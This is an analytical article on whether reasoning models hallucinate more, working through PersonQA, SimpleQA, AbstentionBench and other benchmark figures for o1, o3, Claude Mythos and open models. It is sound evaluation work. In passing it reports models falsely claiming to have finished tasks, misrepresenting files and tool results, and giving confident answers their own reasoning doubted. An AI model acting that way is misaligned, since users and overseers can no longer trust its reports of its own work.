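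|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 63% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 92% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 84% | 57% | 75% |

The attempt rates assume that a model abstained whenever it was neither right nor wrong. OpenAI describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but if accuracy and hallucination rate were both shares of attempts, they would add up to 100% for each model, and o1's add up to only 63%. The hallucination rate is probably a share of all questions, as it was in the SimpleQA results for o4-mini, for which OpenAI later published all three grades. Some of the remainder could still be partial answers rather than abstentions.

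o3's rate of 33% is about twice o1's 16%, and headlines said that o3 hallucinated twice as much. Per attempt, its error rate was only 1.4 times as high. Among questions not answered correctly it was 2.7 times as high, which makes o3 the worst of the three models by that measure, even though o4-mini gave 15 more wrong answers per 100 questions.

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models have less knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. It also compared o3 with o1, writing that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which increases the number of both accurate and inaccurate claims. It added that understanding the cause would take more research.

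Answering more questions doesn't explain the whole increase by itself. If o3 had attempted 92% of the questions with o1's error rate of 25% per attempt, it would have answered about 23% of all questions wrong instead of 33%. So about 7 of its 17 additional wrong answers per 100 questions come from the higher attempt rate, and about 10 come from the higher error rate per attempt. That error rate may have risen only because the additional questions o3 attempted were harder.

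### Two explanations for the same totals

For every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If, for simplicity, we assume that o3 attempted all 63 of the questions that o1 attempted, there are two possible explanations. o3 may have been as reliable as o1 on those 63 and guessed badly on the other 29, or it may have been less reliable than o1 on everything. The table shows how each explanation would divide o3's answers.

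| o3's answers, per 100 questions | Equally reliable, with poor extra guesses | Less reliable on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Right, on the 63 that o1 attempted | 47 | 40 |
| Wrong, on the 63 that o1 attempted | 16 | 23 |
| Right, on the 29 others | 12 | 19 |
| Wrong, on the 29 others | 17 | 10 |
| Right, in total | 59 | 59 |
| Wrong, in total | 33 | 33 |

OpenAI published only the totals, which are consistent with both possibilities and with many other divisions of o3's 33 wrong answers. If o3 gave x wrong answers on the 63 questions that o1 attempted, it gave 33 − x on the 29 others. That number has to be between 0 and 29, so x can be anything from 4 to 33. On the questions that o1 attempted, o3's error rate could therefore have been anywhere from 6% to 52%, compared with o1's 25%.

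A uniform drop in reliability seems unlikely. o1 presumably declined to answer the questions it found hardest, and o3 probably found many of them hard too, so its additional errors should be concentrated there. But a smaller drop is quite possible. The totals would still match if o3 was wrong on 19 of the 63 questions (30%) and 14 of the 29 others (48%).

Compared with o1, o4-mini attempted 21 more questions per 100 but got 11 fewer right. This means o1 must have correctly answered at least 11 questions per 100 that o4-mini did not, so extra guessing can't be the whole explanation.

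Whether o3 lost knowledge or only guessed more matters a great deal to OpenAI, because the two problems need different fixes. It matters less to someone reading an o3 answer, because a poor guess on a question that o1 would have declined looks like any other answer. Under either explanation, 36% of o3's answers on PersonQA were wrong, up from 25% for o1. Answering more questions is therefore a weak defense unless the model also marks which answers are guesses.

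The 12 additional right answers do count in o3's favor. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives o1 the better net score, 31 to 26, but o3 comes out ahead if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.71 times the credit for a right one.

### What OpenAI could check

OpenAI could settle most of this question from its own records. Those records grade o1 and o3 on each test question as right, wrong or declined, which gives nine possible combinations, such as "o1 declined, o3 wrong". The published totals show how many questions each model got right, got wrong and declined, but they leave four of the nine combination counts free to vary.

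The most useful comparison is between the number of questions that o1 got right and o3 got wrong, and the number that o1 got wrong and o3 got right. If the two numbers are about equal, and most of o3's additional errors are on questions that o1 declined, o3 mainly guessed more. If the first number is much larger, o3 became less reliable on questions that o1 could answer.

A single run of each model wouldn't be enough, because some answers would change from right to wrong by chance even between two runs of o1. OpenAI would have to ask each model every question several times and check whether answers changed more between models than between runs of the same model.

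A risk-coverage curve would help show whether o3 could have matched o1's reliability by answering fewer questions. A tester would keep o3's most confident answers to 63 of every 100 questions, which is o1's attempt rate, and count the errors. If there were fewer than o1's 16, o3 would be the more reliable model at that rate, and a confidence threshold could have prevented most of its extra errors. More than 16 would mean that o3 was worse than o1 at answering selectively, even if it knew more.

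### A smaller difference on SimpleQA

OpenAI called the effect minor on SimpleQA. o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and 44% incorrectly, while o3 answered 49% correctly and 51% incorrectly. If the remaining questions were again abstentions, o1 attempted 91% of the questions and o3 attempted all of them. Per 100 questions, o3 made nine more attempts than o1 and gave two more right answers and seven more wrong ones.

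Errors per attempt rose only from 48% for o1 to 51% for o3. The error rate when not correct rose from 83% to 100%, because o3 never abstained. The totals are again consistent with either extra guesses that were right about one time in five or slightly lower accuracy on all questions. The latter would require only about two more errors on the 91 questions that o1 attempted.

OpenAI's figures for o3 have changed by more than that. The GPT-5 system card, published four months later, lists o3 as right on 54% of SimpleQA questions and wrong on 46%. Compared with o1's April figures, this would give o3 seven more right answers per 100 questions and only two more wrong ones. That comparison is unreliable because the settings may have changed between the two cards. But a difference that a new test run could reverse is poor evidence that o3 was less reliable, and most of the evidence that it was comes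 from PersonQA.

### Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, shows a similar change on the public part of AA-Omniscience. Anthropic counted each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

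Its net score was 57, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error, and higher than that of any other Claude model. Mythos 5.1 declined only about 2% of the questions, so it must have been right on roughly 77% and wrong on roughly 21%. (Artificial Analysis's lower net score of 46 for Fable 5.1 comes from the harder version 1.1.)

A nearly unchanged net score means the additional wrong answers roughly canceled the additional right ones. If Mythos 5.1 did as well as Mythos 5 on the questions both attempted, about half of its extra answers were right, compared with 41% of o3's extra answers on PersonQA under the same assumption. A developer who looked only at net scores would have seen almost no change, even though users were getting more false answers.

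Mythos 5 was not especially reluctant to answer either, though Mythos 5.1 was even less so. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't give the right one.

Mythos 5.1 improved on other kinds of false statement. In Anthropic's automated tests of conversations and computer tasks, it misrepresented files, tool results and earlier messages significantly less often than previous models. It also made fewer false claims to have finished a task. Users could reasonably have found it more reliable than Mythos 5 for summarizing documents but less reliable for answering trivia questions.

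### Questions that have no answer

o1 and Mythos 5 were already reasoning models, so comparing them with their successors can't show what reasoning itself does to hallucinations. It is more informative to compare a reasoning model with the ordinary model that its developers started from. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, made two such comparisons at Meta.

Their benchmark combines 20 question sets and includes more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. In one example, a dog owner with a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions contain a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or have answers that changed after the model's training. The researchers also took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final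 question, which removed the information needed to answer it.

They report recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. No definite answer can be right, so P, the share of attempts that are correct, is zero. In the formulas for short answers, the error rate per question and the error rate when not correct then both equal the attempt rate, and the error rate per attempt is always 100%. The benchmark therefore measures how often a model answers when it shouldn't, and a lucky guess can't improve the result.

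The two reasoning models were a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger model R1, and s1.1, which is based on Qwen 2.5 32B. They abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes their reasoning expressed uncertainty but they still gave a definite final answer. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy on ordinary reasoning problems but generally made them abstain even less.

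Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked abstention in the model Tülu 3 across its stages of training. Abstention fell in the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. This reward may explain the drop if it encourages guessing in the same way as a benchmark scored by accuracy.

This is good evidence that some reasoning training makes models less willing to abstain, because each reasoning model started from the ordinary model it was compared with. It is much weaker evidence about o3, because the two reasoning models learned from examples of other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning. And PersonQA questions have answers, so a model that guesses will sometimes be right.

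The grading also differs from SimpleQA's. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or adds caveats, while SimpleQA's grader would mark a hedged wrong answer as incorrect. Part of the 24% drop could therefore come from models that stopped hedging, a change SimpleQA would not measure. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small Llama model as their grader. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but they checked it on answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models.

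Later research suggests that the models may have less trouble recognizing unanswerable questions than declining to answer them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and found that they reasoned for at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. They were also worse at abstaining than the ordinary versions of the same models, which the paper attributes to reasoning training. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention, which suggests that models can be trained both to reason and to abstain.

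### When lower accuracy is mistaken for hallucination

Closed-book questions are closer to the dispute about o3. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions, and compared each model with an ordinary counterpart. They conclude that whether reasoning models hallucinate more depends on whether developers fine-tune them on worked examples of reasoning and then use reinforcement learning, or use only one of these steps.

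The table shows accuracy before and after reasoning training for six of the 12 pairs. For Qwen3-32B, it compares the same model with reasoning turned off and on.

| Training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both steps | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
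| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Examples only | Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's version | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Examples only | Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek's version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All four models trained with both steps became more accurate on both tests. Most of the others lost accuracy, and Yao and colleagues describe them as more prone to hallucination.

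Accuracy alone doesn't support that description. A model's accuracy can fall because it gives more wrong answers or because it abstains more. Phi-4's fell for the second reason when Microsoft trained it to admit when it didn't know. Qwen3-32B with reasoning had an accuracy of 6.7%, so it could have answered the other 93% of the questions wrongly or abstained on almost all of them.

o3 shows the problem especially well. Yao and colleagues cite it as a model that hallucinated more than o1, in contrast to DeepSeek-R1, which improved. But o3's accuracy was higher than o1's on both of OpenAI's tests, so by the measure in their own tables it would have counted as less prone to hallucination. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 may have behaved in much the same way, with more right answers and more wrong ones, and the accuracy figures couldn't reveal it.

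Their other evidence is more relevant to reliability. They found that models trained with only one of the two steps tended to get stuck repeating the same flawed reasoning. Models trained only with reinforcement learning also tended to give final answers that didn't match their reasoning. Such mismatches make a model less reliable. A response stuck in a loop may never reach an answer, which lowers accuracy without necessarily adding a false statement.

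Yao and colleagues also compared the probability that models gave to their answers with how often those answers were right. The match was poor in models trained with only one step. The internal states of these models had also partly lost information about uncertainty, while models trained with both steps had more of it. A model needs some such signal to abstain at the right times, so this supports the view that models with incomplete training did become less reliable.

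DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.3 70B appears in both this study and AbstentionBench. It abstained less on unanswerable questions and lost five percentage points of accuracy on SimpleQA, although it gained one on TriviaQA. Extra guessing can't lower accuracy, so the SimpleQA result suggests that the model also got worse at recalling obscure facts.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but notes that researchers disagree about whether this applies to models that completed both training steps.

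### More reasoning from the same model

Two models may differ in knowledge and training data as well as in reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Users can choose how long many recent models reason, so a tester can vary the amount of reasoning while keeping the model the same.

*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond when they have no knowledge to draw on, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in non-reasoning models. The reasoning models were more likely to abstain when a prompt asked whether something existed, but did much worse on other types of prompt. More reasoning did not raise the hallucination rate further. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b had a lower rate on its medium reasoning setting than on low.

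Unfinished answers may partly explain that improvement. On the medium and high settings, gpt-oss-20b tended to reason past the length limit. If those responses stayed in the total, they would lower the rate just as abstentions do.

*HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against a controlled artificial world, so its results don't depend on models remembering facts. GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 4.8% with reasoning turned off and between 4.8% and 5.0% at three levels of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to about 8% with it. Most of that increase came from questions about cause and effect, where its error rate rose from 19.7% to between 24% and 27%. Its error rate on questions designed to test uncertainty stayed at about 1%.

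These results conflict with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning reduces abstention, though the models and tasks are very different. Two of the models in AbstentionBench learned to reason from examples, and GPT-5.5 is a much newer commercial system. The amount of reasoning doesn't seem to have a consistent effect, so training is a more likely source of the differences between models.

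### Reasoning models that made fewer errors

OpenAI's first reasoning models guessed less than its ordinary models on SimpleQA in 2024, so reasoning does not always make models guess more. The small reasoning model o1-mini and the ordinary GPT-4o mini had almost the same accuracy, 8.1% and 8.6%, but o1-mini was wrong on 63.4% of the questions and GPT-4o mini on 90.5%.

Most of this difference came from abstaining. o1-mini declined 28.5% of the questions, while GPT-4o mini declined 0.9%. GPT-4o mini gave about 28 more answers per 100 questions, but only about 0.5 more correct ones. The reasoning model, o1-mini, was hardly more reliable when it answered, with 88.7% of its answers wrong compared with 91.3% of GPT-4o mini's. With almost nine in ten answers wrong, it is of little use for such questions. But it did better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. If GPT-4o mini had withheld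 answers at random until it was wrong on 63.4% of all questions, the same share as o1-mini, it would have been right on only about 6%, compared with about 8% for o1-mini.

Among the larger models in the same test, o1-preview's share of correct answers was 4.5 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, and its share of wrong answers was 12.7 points lower. It therefore also had a lower error rate on the questions it answered. Both comparisons probably favor the reasoning models, because SimpleQA's questions were filtered against versions of GPT-4. OpenAI also hasn't shown that the models in each pair differ only in reasoning.

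The GPT-5 system card includes a comparison that attempt rates hardly affect. The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking attempted slightly more of SimpleQA's questions than the ordinary gpt-5-main, but a smaller share of its attempts was wrong (42% compared with 51%). o3 also attempted slightly more questions than GPT-4o and had a lower error rate per attempt. So o3 may have declined questions less readily than o1, but on these questions it was still more reliable than the ordinary model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. A later reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, again declined more readily, leaving about half of the same questions unanswered.
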